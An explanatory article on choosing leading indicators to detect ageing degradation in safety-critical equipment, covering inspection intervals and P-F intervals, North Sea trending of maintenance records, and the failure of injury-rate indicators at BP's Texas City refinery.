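# Choosing leading indicators to detect ageing-related degradation in safety-critical systems

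## Ageing, leading indicators and the time available to act

Machines, structures and computer systems can degrade while in service. Steel corrodes and cracks, bearings wear, and a hospital's statistical model can start to predict badly when its patients change. A system is safety-critical if its failure could kill or injure people, and its operators need leading indicators to detect degradation before it fails. A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before a given failure, early enough for someone to act. A lagging indicator, such as a count of leaks or injuries, records failure or harm after it has happened.

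Airline engineers worked out much of the theory in the 1960s and 1970s, as they moved from overhauling equipment at fixed ages to inspecting it for signs of trouble. Regulators of chemical plants and oil platforms later took up the same questions as these installations grew old. An operator can usually measure plenty of things, but has to find out which failure a given measurement warns of and whether the warning leaves enough time to act.

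### Condition and calendar age

Ageing, in the engineering sense, depends little on how old equipment is. *Plant ageing*, a 2006 research report (RR509) from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that what matters is how much people know about the equipment's condition and the factors that drive its degradation. *Regulatory Inspection of Ageing Assets* (Redshaw, 2011) defines an ageing component as one that suffers material deterioration and damage, usually but not necessarily with time in service, and grows more likely to fail. Equipment also counts as ageing if nobody has enough information to tell how far it may have deteriorated. So a thirty-year-old vessel with a good inspection record may be less of a concern than a ten-year-old one whose records are missing.

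*Ageing plant*, Berry's presentation on HSE's experience with hazardous industries, points out that RR509 also covers obsolescence. A control system can stay exactly as delivered and still become less fit for its task because spare parts have run out or the equipment around it has changed. Ageing here therefore means any change during service in a system's condition or its fitness for the task, whether or not that change tracks the system's age in years.

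Age alone is a poor guide to when to intervene on most complex equipment, because the chance of failure often does not rise in step with age. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, Nowlan and Heap (1978) analysed how the chance of failure varied with age for aircraft equipment at United Airlines. Some 89% of the items had no wear-out zone, meaning no age beyond which failure became rapidly more likely. Only 6% showed pronounced wear-out, and the other 5% grew gradually more likely to fail. In one sample of 50 newly installed jet engines, 21 failed before 2,000 operating hours, and their ages at failure did not cluster around the average of 861 hours. A complex item can fail in many ways, each with its own typical age, and the mixture hides any pattern. Simpler parts such as tyres, brake pads and pieces of airframe do wear out, and Nowlan and Heap supported life limits for parts prone to metal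 fatigue.

The harm caused by ageing is hard to establish. HSE hired a consultancy, ESR Technology, to search the accident databases, and published the results in 2010 as the *Plant Ageing Study* (RR823). Its best-known figures come from the European Union's Major Accident Reporting System (MARS). The consultants attributed 96 losses of containment between 1980 and 2006 to ageing plant. A loss of containment is the escape of a hazardous substance from its vessel or pipe. The 96 incidents made up 28% of all the losses of containment with major-accident potential in the database. They killed 11 people, injured 183 and cost more than €170 million.

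These are fairly rough estimates. *The Importance of Recognising and Managing Ageing Plant* (Mansfield, Atkinson and Worsley) describes how ESR arrived at them. The incident reports varied so much in detail that keyword searches were of little use, so the analysts read all 348 and judged each one. In 54 reports the cause was uncertain or missing. The 28% is 96 out of all 348 reports; out of the 294 with usable causes, the share is nearer 33%. The analysts trusted their classification of corrosion, fatigue and erosion, but were much less sure about control systems and safeguards. Ageing incidents were, if anything, less deadly than average, with 11 deaths in 96 incidents against 124 in all 348. However, leaks from deteriorated vessels and pipes cost more than the average incident, at €2.6 million against €2.3 million.

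The share is much lower in Britain's accident reports. For 1996 to 2008, the consultants could attribute only 173 losses of containment, or 5.5%, to ageing. HSE suspects that the true number is much higher, because the reports say little about underlying causes and companies often have to file them before investigations are finished. A later presentation on British policy, *Asset Integrity*, reports 140 ageing-related incidents between 2007 and 2013 at major-hazard sites alone. That is more per year than the earlier count, but HSE launched an inspection programme on ageing plant in 2010, and people may have found more cases simply because they were looking for them.

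### What a measurement leads and what it lags

Engineers start with a failure mode, which is one specific way a component or system can stop doing its job, and then look for an indicator of it. Nowlan and Heap use the example of an electrical generator. A bearing wears, the generator vibrates, and eventually the bearing seizes and the power stops. Vibration is a sensible thing to measure for that failure mode, but it may give no warning if the generator's insulation breaks down instead.

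Even for a single failure mode, whether a measurement is leading or lagging depends on the event it is compared with. The thickness of a pipe wall, for example, lags corrosion but leads a leak, because the wall becomes thin after it corrodes and before it leaks. Nowlan and Heap describe a jet engine in which 24 bolts helped to hold an air seal in place. A broken bolt was a failure of the bolt but only a warning for the engine, which would suffer major damage if the set of bolts gave way and the seal came loose. Broken bolts stayed trapped inside, so a mechanic could turn the fan slowly by hand, listen at the tailcone and count the rattles. The engine could stay in service with three or fewer broken bolts. If there were four or more, mechanics had to examine the inside within 75 hours using a borescope, a viewing instrument for enclosed spaces.

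The limit of four bolts is a threshold, the value at which an alert goes out or someone must act. Airlines face a trade-off when they set a threshold for retreading worn tyres. Nowlan and Heap count a tyre as failed once wear has exposed the layers beneath the tread and left it unfit for retreading. If the limit is too close to that point, a tyre can pass one inspection and be ruined before the next, but if it is too cautious, the airline retreads tyres with plenty of usable tread left.

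Thresholds also produce two kinds of error. A miss is a failure that came without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning with no failure or damage behind it. In the bolt inspection, the ordinary clanking of the engine's blades was an obvious potential source of false alarms, and mechanics had instructions not to mistake it for loose bolts. False alarms are hard to count because a correct warning leads to a repair, which prevents the predicted failure. Someone has to examine the removed part to see whether it was damaged.

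A correct warning does not always prevent a failure. Berry describes a manifold, a branching section of pipework, that carried very toxic gases and sprang a pinhole leak when it was less than 18 months old. The plant had been unstable and had shut down and restarted unusually often. During cold starts, some of the gas condensed into droplets, which eroded the metal at particular spots far faster than normal running did. Contractors measured the wall and reported that in places it had reached or passed the minimum allowable thickness. Their reports went to a site engineer who had a backlog of work following a badly managed reorganisation. The site began to inspect more often, but nobody stopped production, and senior managers were apparently unaware of the problem. Wall thickness was an effective leading indicator here. Because the manifold was so new, the case also illustrates why HSE defines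 ageing by condition.

The site's record of leaks would have given it no warning, which is the general problem with counting failures that are rare and severe. If a plant has a major leak on average once in a hundred years, at random, the chance of a decade without one is about 90%. If deterioration doubles the rate, that chance is still about 82%, so ten years without a leak barely distinguish a sound plant from a deteriorating one. Pooling data from several plants is of limited help, because a hundred plant-years without a leak are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of three leaks per hundred plant-years. When a critical failure does occur, the operator changes something to prevent a repetition, so the old count comes from equipment that no longer exists in that form. Nowlan and Heap saw that the aim is to have no such failures, and therefore no data from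 which to calculate a rate. The scarcity of failures also makes it hard to test a leading indicator.

### The P-F interval

Lead time is the time between an indicator's first usable warning and the failure. Maintenance engineers plan for it using the P-F interval, which comes from reliability-centred maintenance, a method of choosing maintenance tasks according to how each item fails and the consequences of failure. Nowlan and Heap, who set out the method, distinguished a potential failure, a detectable condition which shows that failure is approaching, from a functional failure, when the item no longer does what its user requires. The P-F interval is the time from when a developing failure can first be detected (P) to the functional failure (F).

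For example, a new metal part has its full resistance to failure. Repeated loading reduces that resistance, but for a long time the damage isn't visible. Then a crack appears (P), resistance drops faster as the crack grows, and finally the part can no longer carry its load (F). The operator can act at the first visible crack or wait for a longer one. Waiting gets more use out of the part but leaves less time before failure and requires more frequent inspections.

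Nowlan and Heap set three requirements for using inspection on a failure mode: inspectors must be able to detect the loss of resistance, they must have a definite condition to look for, and the interval between this condition and failure (the P-F interval) must be reasonably consistent. The last requirement causes the most difficulty. The reliability-centred maintenance manual of the US Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR, 2016) gives the example of three similar items with P-F intervals of 650, 700 and 920 hours. Where safety is at stake, the planner should use the shortest. Cracks can start at unpredictable ages, so long as they then develop at a similar pace. The toxic-gas manifold did not meet this requirement because the restarts sped up the thinning, so an inspection schedule designed for steady running would have allowed too much time between inspections.

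Estimates of the interval come from laboratory tests, calculation, service records or the judgement of people who know the equipment, and sometimes from extrapolating past readings. If these sources don't give a reasonable and consistent figure, NAVAIR recommends another kind of task, such as replacing the part at a fixed age.

The time between inspections has to be shorter than the estimated P-F interval, which is the time from when a defect becomes detectable to when the part fails. Suppose a crack is detectable for 200 hours before the part fails, and mechanics inspect the part every 300 hours. A crack that becomes detectable just after one inspection can make the part fail before the next. If cracks start at random times, the part will fail before mechanics have a chance to find a third of them. If mechanics inspect every 200 hours, they have a chance to find every crack, but possibly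 only in the last hour before failure. Even if inspections find every detectable crack, the warning time can be as short as the P-F interval minus the inspection interval. The operator needs that time to take the equipment out of use, find a spare and make the repair.

### Eight looks at one crack

Real inspections are far from perfect, so planners allow for several within the P-F interval. Keep the crack that is detectable for 200 hours and inspect every 25 hours, which gives eight looks. Let each look have a probability of only 0.3 of finding the crack. A single look then misses it with probability 0.7. If the looks are independent, the chance that all eight miss is 0.7 multiplied by itself eight times:

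0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058, or about 6%.

A rather bad inspection, done often enough, turns into a tolerable one. NAVAIR runs the calculation in the other direction, starting from the risk that the operator will accept. The formula, which also appears in Reliabilityweb's *RCM on condition task interval determination*, is

n = ln(P_acc) / ln(1 − θ),

where n is the number of looks needed, P_acc is the acceptable probability of failure and θ is the probability that one look finds the fault. To get the risk down to 1% with θ = 0.3, n comes to 12.9. That means 13 looks, or one about every 15 hours.

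The useful window may also be shorter than the P-F interval. If the equipment has to keep running after someone finds the crack, NAVAIR subtracts the time needed to correct it before dividing by the number of inspections. If the repair takes 50 hours to arrange, only the six inspections in the first 150 hours are useful, and the chance of missing the crack rises to about 12%.

All of this depends on the inspections being independent, which is a strong assumption. Every inspection may miss a crack for the same reason. The crack may sit under a bracket, the probe may be out of calibration, or the inspector may never have learned to check that corner. Repeating the inspection then doesn't help. If a method can detect three cracks in ten and always misses the other seven, the chance of missing a crack stays near 70% however often the mechanic uses it.

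Most cases probably fall between 6% and 70%. Suppose one crack in ten is undetectable by the method and each inspection has a one-in-three chance of finding any of the others. A single inspection would still find 30% of all cracks on average, so a trial of single inspections would not reveal that some are undetectable. Eight inspections would miss about 13.5% of cracks, more than twice the figure under independence, and further inspections could never bring that below 10%. The formula has no term for such differences between cracks. NAVAIR cautions planners against using any formula whose assumptions they do not understand, but the independence assumption in this one is easy to overlook.

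Past that point, an operator gains more from a different kind of measurement than from inspecting more often. For wear, NAVAIR lists the amount of material lost, the vibration of a rotating part and the heat from friction, each of which can reveal the same failure mode through a different physical effect. Vibration, for example, may reveal wear on a surface that nobody can see. But the two measurements need to stay separate up to and including the decision. If both sets of results go to one engineer with a backlog, as the thickness reports did at Berry's chemical plant, a single cause can still make both ineffective.

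## North Sea platforms: forecasting from inspection and maintenance records

On North Sea oil and gas platforms, contractors measure the thickness of pipes and vessels, technicians test shutdown valves, and a computer system logs repairs. Berry reports that by about 2013, half of the fixed platforms on the UK Continental Shelf, Britain's part of the seabed, had passed their original design life. Their owners wanted to know whether the equipment would last for years more, but the records covered only the past. HSE advised them to plot the records over time and extend the line. This is reasonable for some kinds of damage, but the worked examples behind the advice use invented data, and the forecast in one of them is wrong by seven years.

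### What the inspectors found

HSE examined the industry in two long campaigns. According to HSE's *Key programme final reports*, Key Programme 3 (KP3) ran from 2004 to 2007 and dealt with asset integrity, an installation's ability to do its job while protecting people and the environment. Inspectors looked at the maintenance of safety-critical equipment on nearly 100 installations, about 40% of the total. Berry reports that the infrastructure was in poor condition on more than half of them, and that operators had trouble assessing postponed work and clearing backlogs.

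Key Programme 4 (KP4) dealt with ageing and life extension. HSE piloted it with three operators, found that they did not explicitly consider ageing when extending an installation's life, and launched the full programme in July 2010. Inspectors used templates, or standard sets of questions, on topics such as corrosion, structures and fire. The main inspections took place onshore and offshore between 2011 and 2013, according to HSE's *Ageing and life extension of offshore installations*. Maslin counts 33 inspected installations in *Protecting assets through better data trending*.

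HSE's research report RR1075, *Benefits of data management and data trending in the UK Continental Shelf*, gives two key findings from KP4. Operators could make better use of trending (tracking how a measurement changes over time), and they had no leading indicators suitable for deciding whether to extend an installation's life. Chambers and Harte (2015) give the fullest account of the problem in *Data Trending to Support Ageing and Life Extension (ALE)*. They talked to HSE inspectors, operators' engineers and specialist contractors, and were told that almost nobody trended data for life-extension decisions.

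That evidence comes from conversations, so it doesn't show how many operators followed each practice. Maslin also reports exceptions, with HSE crediting operators for using trends to plan the maintenance of fire and explosion systems and for analysing trends in structural defects. However, HSE found that operators commonly waited for electrical and control equipment to break before fixing it.

### From a lagging indicator to a forecast

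Chambers and Harte argue that trending turns a lagging indicator into a leading one. An indicator such as this month's number of breakdowns describes the present condition of the equipment, but a decision on life extension depends on its future condition, so the indicator is lagging for that purpose. If an engineer plots the indicator over time and fits a line, the line gives a date when the value will cross its limit. RR1075 makes the same argument.

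Trending inspection and maintenance records helps most when the measured quantity starts to change well before the failure that matters. Wall thickness falls before a leak occurs, and its trend also gives an estimate of how much time is left. A count of leaks shows a trend only after several have occurred, and by then the operator can use it only to forecast more leaks.

Chambers and Harte list nine kinds of record that inspectors came across during KP4 and suggest what a trend in each could reveal. Most of these trends could also have a harmless cause, which the list doesn't cover.

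| Record | What a trend could reveal | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment reliability and availability | When a machine will need repair or replacement; obsolete parts; poor maintenance | Heavier use, or fuller reporting of breakdowns |
| Bypass records (staff switching off a protective function) | Problems in maintaining critical equipment | A busy period of planned testing |
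| Process alarm rates | Changed operating conditions, deteriorating equipment | New alarm settings |
| Demands on automatic safety systems | Changed operating conditions, deteriorating equipment | A run of planned restarts |
| Deferred maintenance | Shortage of skilled staff, spare parts or beds offshore | A new rule for what counts as deferred |
| Risk assessments for running with a defect | Defects arriving faster than staff can close them out | Stricter rules on when to write an assessment |
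| Condition-monitoring findings | Degradation of a particular item | New sensors or a new contractor |
| Audit findings on safety-critical equipment | Faults that keep returning | Auditors choosing different equipment |
| Incident and near-miss investigations | A change in safety culture | Greater willingness to report |

The demand rate on safety systems deserves particular attention because it directly affects the risk. If an automatic shutdown system fails on one demand in a hundred and the process needs it once a year, a demand will go unmet once a century on average. If the process becomes less stable and needs the system four times a year, a demand will go unmet once every 25 years, even though the system still performs just as well in tests.

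Deferred maintenance is a weaker guide to the condition of any one item, because work can only be overdue if somebody scheduled it. Berry describes an explosion at an onshore site where old ducts with holes in them carried flammable gas. A replacement valve lacked the stops that had kept the original from closing completely. When the pressure in the duct dropped below the pressure outside, air came in and the mixture exploded. The ducts had no set inspection interval. Berry judges that an indicator of overdue inspections would have missed both the ducts and the valve, but that the site could have tracked how often the process went outside its limits or operators used manual overrides. There is a wider dispute about whether such management indicators predict major accidents, and the Texas City refinery is its central case.

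### Maintenance rework on a fictional installation

Chambers and Harte's first worked example uses fictional data on rework, the share of maintenance jobs that must be redone. The data cover 11 months from the summer of 2013, and the monthly percentage tends to rise. A straight line through the data reaches the installation's limit of 2.5% in July 2015. A cautious allowance for scatter in the data brings that date forward to February 2015.

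Chambers and Harte describe this as a range from February to July, but on their graph July is the most likely date. Scatter in the other direction would push the crossing well past July. The line also extends 12 months past the last data point, which is longer than the period the data cover.

Small percentages are also noisy. Suppose the crew does 400 jobs a month and on average 1.5% of them, or six jobs, need redoing. Chance alone will often make it four or eight, which is 1% or 2%. A few high months at the end of a short record can therefore produce a convincing upward trend when the underlying rate hasn't changed.

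The example is more useful as a prompt to investigate than as a forecast, and Chambers and Harte use it in roughly that way. Nothing breaks when rework reaches 2.5%, but a rising rate could mean that skilled technicians have left, the right spare parts are no longer available or the equipment is deteriorating. The operator can investigate all three without relying on the forecast date.

### A vessel wall that starts to thin faster

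For corrosion, the forecast is a simple division:

remaining life = (measured thickness − minimum allowable thickness) / corrosion rate

Maslin quotes an example from Tony Hetherington, a senior HSE official. If a structure can safely lose half its wall thickness and corrodes at 2% of the original thickness a year, it will last about 25 years. If the rate rises to 6% after ten years, the wall has already lost 20% and will lose the remaining 30% in only five years, reaching its limit in year 15.

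The second example by Chambers and Harte has the same problem. The data are simulated thickness readings at two fixed points on a vessel over about six years, with a minimum allowable thickness of 3 mm. From October 2004 to February 2008 the wall thins steadily, and a straight line fits well. Corrosion then speeds up, and a new straight line fits the later readings equally well. At the second test point, the wall reaches 3 mm by January 2011. Extending the first line would have put that date around the start of 2018.

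The dates alone are enough to estimate how much the corrosion sped up. In February 2008 the first line predicted that the wall would last about 9.9 more years, but it lasted 2.9. The same thickness remained to be lost in both cases, so the corrosion rate must have risen by a factor of about 9.9 / 2.9 ≈ 3.4.

Because corrosion rates vary, engineers usually inspect again before more than half the predicted remaining life has passed. API 510, an American inspection code for pressure vessels, sets the interval between internal inspections at half the remaining life or ten years, whichever is shorter. HSE's *Offshore Installations* page lists the code among the resources for offshore operators. If corrosion speeds up just after an inspection, a half-life interval is short enough only if the rate no more than doubles, because at twice the rate the wall lasts half the predicted time.

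In the simulated vessel, k was about 3.4. An operator who set the next inspection from the February 2008 reading would have returned five years later, in early 2013. By then the wall would have been below its minimum for two years.

More frequent readings help, but the engineer still has to decide how much of the record to use. By February 2009, a year after the change, the wall had about 1.9 years left. Averaging the corrosion rate over the whole record since October 2004 would have given about 4.2 years. Half of that is 2.1 years, so even under the cautious rule the inspector would have arrived slightly too late. Using only the latest readings would show a change sooner but cause more false alarms. If each reading can be wrong by 0.2 mm, two readings a year apart can differ by 0.4 mm even with no corrosion.

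Chambers and Harte acknowledge that the main difficulty is timing. They fitted the second line after the change had become visible, which could have been too late on a real vessel. Berry's toxic-gas manifold is a real example of this problem.

Monitoring the causes of corrosion would give a better warning. Hetherington recommends tracking changes in a platform's produced fluids as well as the performance of its equipment, and Berry wants production staff to tell engineers about process conditions that affect ageing. A change in the fluid can show up before the wall has lost much metal, so the operator can shorten the inspection interval without waiting for thickness readings to show faster loss.

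The forecast also assumes that the type of damage will not change and that the measured spots represent the rest of the vessel. Uniform thinning reduces the average thickness, but pitting can perforate a wall whose average thickness has barely changed, so Chambers and Harte suggest tracking the depth of the deepest pits over time where pitting is likely. Nobody can measure an entire vessel, and their straight-line trends cover only the measured points. Statistical methods can estimate the minimum thickness over a larger area from a sample, but they require specialist knowledge and assumptions about how the damage is spread.

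### Shutdown valves that pass until they fail

Emergency shutdown valves offer something closer to a real test. The valve on a platform's riser, the pipe that comes up from the seabed, has to cut the platform off from the pipeline in an emergency. Operators test these valves regularly. Hetherington describes one designed to close in 8 seconds that slows to 12 and then 18 seconds but passes every test because it stays within the time limit. *Learning from the Causes of Failures of Offshore Riser Emergency Shutdown Valves* (Goff, 2016) gives 60 seconds as the most common limit, so a valve designed to close in 8 seconds could take seven times as long and still pass.

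Recording the times would reveal the slowdown, but the date of failure would remain quite uncertain. Suppose the valve takes 8, 12 and 18 seconds in three successive tests. A straight line fitted to these times rises by 5 seconds per test and exceeds the 60-second limit at the ninth test from now. But each time is also one and a half times the previous one. If that continues, the next three times are 27, 40.5 and about 61 seconds, and the valve fails at the third test from now. At two tests a year, Goff's estimate of the average, the two forecasts are three years apart. The data give little reason to reject the straight line, which is within 0.7 seconds of all three readings.

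Goff studied actual failures. HSE's database held 179 reports from about seven years, though some were duplicates or about other valves. Operators gave details of 104 cases in a survey. About a third of the failures happened when the platform needed the valve, rather than in a test. Goff estimates that 1.2% of tests ended in failure, against an industry standard of 1%. The true rate may well be higher, because Goff counted failures only from operators who answered the survey but estimated the number of tests for all the valves.

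Closing times could not have predicted all of these failures. The valve closed too slowly in 14 cases and did not close at all in 68. A trend in closing times is well suited to predicting slow closure, but whether it can predict a failure to close depends on the cause. Corrosion and sticking were the most common immediate causes, at 24 and 23 cases, and both can build up gradually, but an electrical part in the control system may stop working suddenly. KP4 found that operators commonly recorded only a pass or a fail, and nobody can tell from those records whether the valves slowed down before they stuck.

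Some warning signs were visible without trend analysis. Of the valves that failed, 45% had failed before, and operators had returned 29 of them to service after only lubricating them or working them open and shut. This suggests that repairs often left the cause in place. Measuring how well an earlier failure predicts the next one would also require the percentage of still-working valves that had failed before.

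The Buncefield fuel depot is a more serious case of a recurring fault. A storage tank there overflowed in 2005 and caused a huge explosion. The tank's level gauge had kept sticking, and the separate cut-off switch did not work. In *Offshore*, Cooper and Brooker draw on their work as lawyers on the prosecution and list the failure to track the performance of these two devices over time among the underlying causes. The repeated sticking was a usable warning about the gauge but not about the switch, which needed its own test.

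### Why the records often cannot support a trend

Offshore operators keep their maintenance records in a computerised maintenance management system, usually SAP or Maximo. Its main purpose is to issue work orders and record their completion. Chambers and Harte found that the records leave out much of the information needed for a forecast.

Test results are the most obvious gap. The system typically stores a short summary such as "pass" or "fail", with any measurements in a separate document. For electrical equipment in areas where gas could explode, the entry is "OK" or "defect", so even a hundred "OK" entries don't show whether the equipment was in excellent condition or about to fail.

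Thickness readings often stay with the contractor who took them, because the operator asks only for conclusions and actions. The operator may lose access to the readings if it changes contractor. Reports also sometimes omit the exact location of a reading. This can invalidate the corrosion calculation, because readings from two places can differ for reasons unrelated to time.

Another problem is the tag, the code that identifies equipment in the system. A tag usually refers to a position on the platform, and a motor, gearbox and pump may all share one. When technicians replace the pump, the new one inherits the old one's tag and failure history. Four pumps that each failed once then look like one pump that failed four times, so an engineer cannot calculate how long a pump lasts or tell whether the latest one is wearing out. Chambers and Harte recommend giving each physical item its own tag,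 which would stay with it when it moves, along with the record of its running hours and failures.

Engineers who want to analyse the data have to request a report from the IT department, which may misunderstand the request and have to start again. Many instead copy the figures into a personal spreadsheet, which nobody checks, colleagues can't see, and may disappear when its owner changes jobs. Records also go missing when platforms are sold. Large companies have sold many of their older North Sea assets to smaller ones, and Chambers and Harte heard of cases in which equipment and maintenance records never reached the buyer. Their evidence is anecdotal, but the loss would matter most on these older platforms, because engineers would have nothing to compare with a corrosion rate calculated from one new survey.

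Most of the remedies cost little compared with new sensors. An operator can require measurements as well as verdicts, ask contractors for the raw readings, and use the standard fault codes in ISO 14224, an international standard for reliability data. Finding people to interpret the results is harder. Chambers and Harte note that the industry employs few experienced reliability engineers.

### What regulators and industry guidance ask for

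Under British guidance, operators should know the condition of their equipment and how it is changing, but they can largely choose their own indicators. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on the Management of Ageing and Life Extension* (2012) tells them to analyse test and maintenance results for trends. They should also record the condition in which technicians found an item, including defects repaired on the spot. If a valve sticks and then closes normally after lubrication, recording only the second result will make the trend look flat. Postponing work on safety-critical equipment requires a risk assessment and a stated time limit.

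The Offshore Major Accident Regulator still refers operators to that document in *Integrity Management of FPSOs/FSUs* (2025), an information sheet on floating production and storage vessels. Inspectors had found hulls corroded beyond their design allowance, repeated deferrals that created insurmountable backlogs, and overdue hull inspections that were hard to see within the total maintenance backlog. On some vessels, the level of hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas that can also attack steel, was far higher than in the operator's earlier assessment. Such a change in operating conditions can invalidate an old corrosion forecast.

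The sheet recommends an accurate register of marine equipment, with the inspection and repair history of each component, and a yearly summary of defects, backlogs, modifications and the main threats to integrity. Senior managers must be able to see all the backlogs, as well as indicators of how well the barriers against major accidents are working. When a vessel reaches the end of its design life, the operator should formally assess it before continuing to use it. The Energy Institute's *Guidelines for life extension of offshore installations* (2017) describe how to do this.

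Norway's rules come closer to the method of Chambers and Harte. An operator needs the regulator's consent to use a facility beyond its planned life. The *Recommended Guidelines for the Management of Life Extension* (2008, revised 2017), from the industry association Offshore Norge, define a system's technical lifetime by predicting when its condition will reach an acceptance level. They recommend quantitative analysis where the main forms of degradation are predictable. Where existing techniques cannot establish the condition, the guidelines allow engineers to use judgement, and operators should identify what information would reduce the uncertainty. Operators should make a new assessment if the condition of a critical system changes unexpectedly. They should normally start the whole process at least two years before the design life ends.

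The Norwegian regulator, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), endorsed the revised guidelines in *Identical letter content of applications for consent to extend producing life* (2020). It also complained that a growing number of applications lacked conclusions about the measures needed for safe operation, and that operators had either not done the supporting analyses or not documented them properly. In *Quality and sound judgement lead to a long life*, a 2025 article on life extension from the regulator, now called Havtil, the structural specialist Gerhard Ersdal says that a facility must be robust and that people must be able to inspect and repair it. Trending cannot cover parts that nobody can reach to inspect, because there are no readings to extrapolate.

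Maintenance remains a problem in both countries' waters. *Summary Report Multinational Audit 2023* (Döerband, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2023) describes joint inspections of drilling installations by North Sea regulators. Of the five installations that received a score for maintenance management, three were broadly compliant, one was poor and one very poor. Inspectors also found obvious equipment defects that the companies' own audits should have caught.

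In March 2026 Havtil published its figures for the Norwegian industry in 2025. The overall indicator for incidents with major-accident potential had improved since 2024 and showed a positive long-term trend. Over the same year, the backlog of preventive maintenance on permanently installed facilities nearly doubled, although companies spent more hours on maintenance than in years before 2024. Safety-critical preventive work was behind schedule at several facilities. Havtil warned that indicators based on past performance offer no guarantee for the future. The overdue work may not have led to incidents yet, or much of it may matter little to major accidents. The totals are not enough to tell which, because they do not show which equipment is overdue for maintenance or what condition it is in.

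## Texas City refinery: whether safety-management indicators predict accidents

A growing maintenance backlog, like the one Havtil reported in Norway, may warn of a major accident. The best-known argument that it does is based on the explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005. Workers there restarted a distillation tower after maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out. At about 1 p.m. the control screen showed less than 2.5 metres of liquid in the tower, but the true depth was 48 metres. The liquid then overflowed through the relief valves and out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

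In 2007, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reported that the way BP measured safety had contributed to the disaster. Managers relied on a low injury rate, which was a very poor measure of the risk of an explosion.

### Five faulty instruments

The CSB found five instruments that did not work properly that day. The level transmitter inferred the depth of liquid from the force on a submerged float. Once liquid covered the float, the reading depended on the liquid's density. That density fell as the tower heated up, so the displayed level dropped while the real one rose. Technicians had probably calibrated the transmitter for the wrong density because its data sheet was out of date. Worn parts had jammed a separate high-level alarm. Dirt covered the inside of the sight glass, a window for reading the level. BP started the unit even though a vent valve had failed to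 open in a test beforehand.

The fifth instrument was the alarm on the drum that received the overflow. Its float had a hole in it. Technicians often tested this alarm by moving the float with a rod, which could set off the alarm even if the float would not have responded to liquid. If managers had tracked the percentage of alarms tested on time, this one could have counted as a success.

### The injury rate and the bonus

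Engineers distinguish personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls that usually hurt one worker, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. A handrail prevents falls but doesn't fix a jammed level alarm. Explosions are so rare that in most years they don't affect the injury rate.

Cost targets made up 50% of the bonus in BP's scheme at Texas City, and safety made up 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which reflects personal safety. Managers' performance contracts also covered deaths, days off work and vehicle accidents, but not process safety. The refinery's process safety staff tracked equipment inspections, relief-valve tests and the completion of safety actions, but by 2004 none of these affected anyone's pay.

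In July 2004 the refinery reported its best injury rate ever to a senior BP executive. Three major accidents that year killed three workers, but a report to the group's chief executive on safety in 2004 left them out. The site's bonus scores went up, and according to the CSB, executives who had considered stepping in at Texas City held back because the injury rate had improved.

However, an internal study in 2002 found many overdue inspections and more than 80 releases of hydrocarbons in two years. It recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance, and a follow-up blamed the refinery's condition on a decade of cuts. BP still asked for a further 25% budget cut in late 2004, and the refinery's manager won back less than half of it. The refinery's maintenance software was SAP, which many North Sea operators also use. The refinery made little use of its records to identify trends, the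 same weakness KP4 found offshore, so planners had no report of instruments that kept failing.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, found the same reliance on injury rates across BP's five American refineries. BP was not unusual, since US rules required companies to record injuries but set no equivalent measure for process safety. But it had less excuse than most companies, because three of its own engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, had published an article recommending separate indicators for major hazards. They wrote it after three incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000.

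### HSE's paired indicators

HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), which engineers usually call HSG254, grew out of the Grangemouth investigation. HSE uses the term "risk control system" for a set of activities that keeps one kind of risk in check, such as inspection and maintenance. Each important system gets at least two indicators. The leading one shows whether people are carrying out the essential tasks, and the lagging one shows whether the system has failed to achieve its purpose. The method has six steps, shown here for inspection and maintenance:

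1. Appoint someone to lead the work and involve the senior managers who will have to act on the results.
2. Decide whether the indicators will cover a plant, a site or the whole company. Then list what could go wrong and the immediate causes. In this example, equipment fails because a part wears out.
3. Identify the risk control system and describe success, which here means that no safety-critical equipment fails through wear. The lagging indicator is the number of such failures. Someone investigates each one.
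4. Pick out the tasks on which success depends and set a leading indicator for each, such as the percentage of safety-critical equipment inspected on schedule. Managers also set a tolerance, the shortfall at which they want to be told. The person responsible for the inspections should not set it.
5. Collect the data, ideally through one person, and show the paired indicators together on a single page.
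6. Review the indicators and tolerances periodically, particularly after changes to the plant or its staff.

HSE recommends a small number of indicators, because busy managers soon lose interest in a long list. It also suggests ways to combine results from several plants, such as turning a site's indicator red if any one plant's indicator is red. This avoids the problem at BP, where serious failures disappeared from reports as staff merged one into the next.

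An inspection can be done on schedule and still not show whether the equipment works, as the drum alarm at Texas City illustrates. A better leading indicator than the percentage of inspections done on schedule would be the percentage of alarms that sound when liquid lifts the float. This takes more work to collect, but it measures whether the alarms work.

If the leading indicator is good but the lagging one is bad, HSE reasonably concludes that the control system is probably ineffective, because people are doing the planned work but the equipment still fails. In the opposite case, HSE suspects that the leading indicator measures something too remote from the critical task. That advice needs care, because when failures are rare, a good lagging result may just mean that the failure hasn't happened yet. An operator who then dropped the leading indicator could lose a correct warning.

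### API's four tiers

The CSB recommended in 2007 that the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry association, and the United Steelworkers union develop a national standard for process safety indicators. In response, API published *Recommended Practice 754* in 2010. The standard, now in its third edition, sorts indicators into four tiers.

| Tier | What it covers | Example | Intended use |
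|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences | A leak causes an injury that keeps a worker off work | Public reporting |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A leak causes a minor fire | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | The liquid in a tower rises above its safe limit | Within the plant |
| 4 | Operating discipline and the performance of management systems | Inspections of critical equipment are overdue | Within the plant |

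Tiers 1 and 2 count losses of primary containment. API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) defines these as unplanned or uncontrolled releases of any material, even steam or nitrogen, from the equipment meant to hold it. A discharge from a relief valve also counts as a loss of containment, and its consequences determine whether it belongs in Tier 1 or 2. Consistent rules like these would have helped at Texas City, where the vent stack had been involved in eight earlier incidents. BP recorded five of them as environmental releases, did not record the other three, and investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

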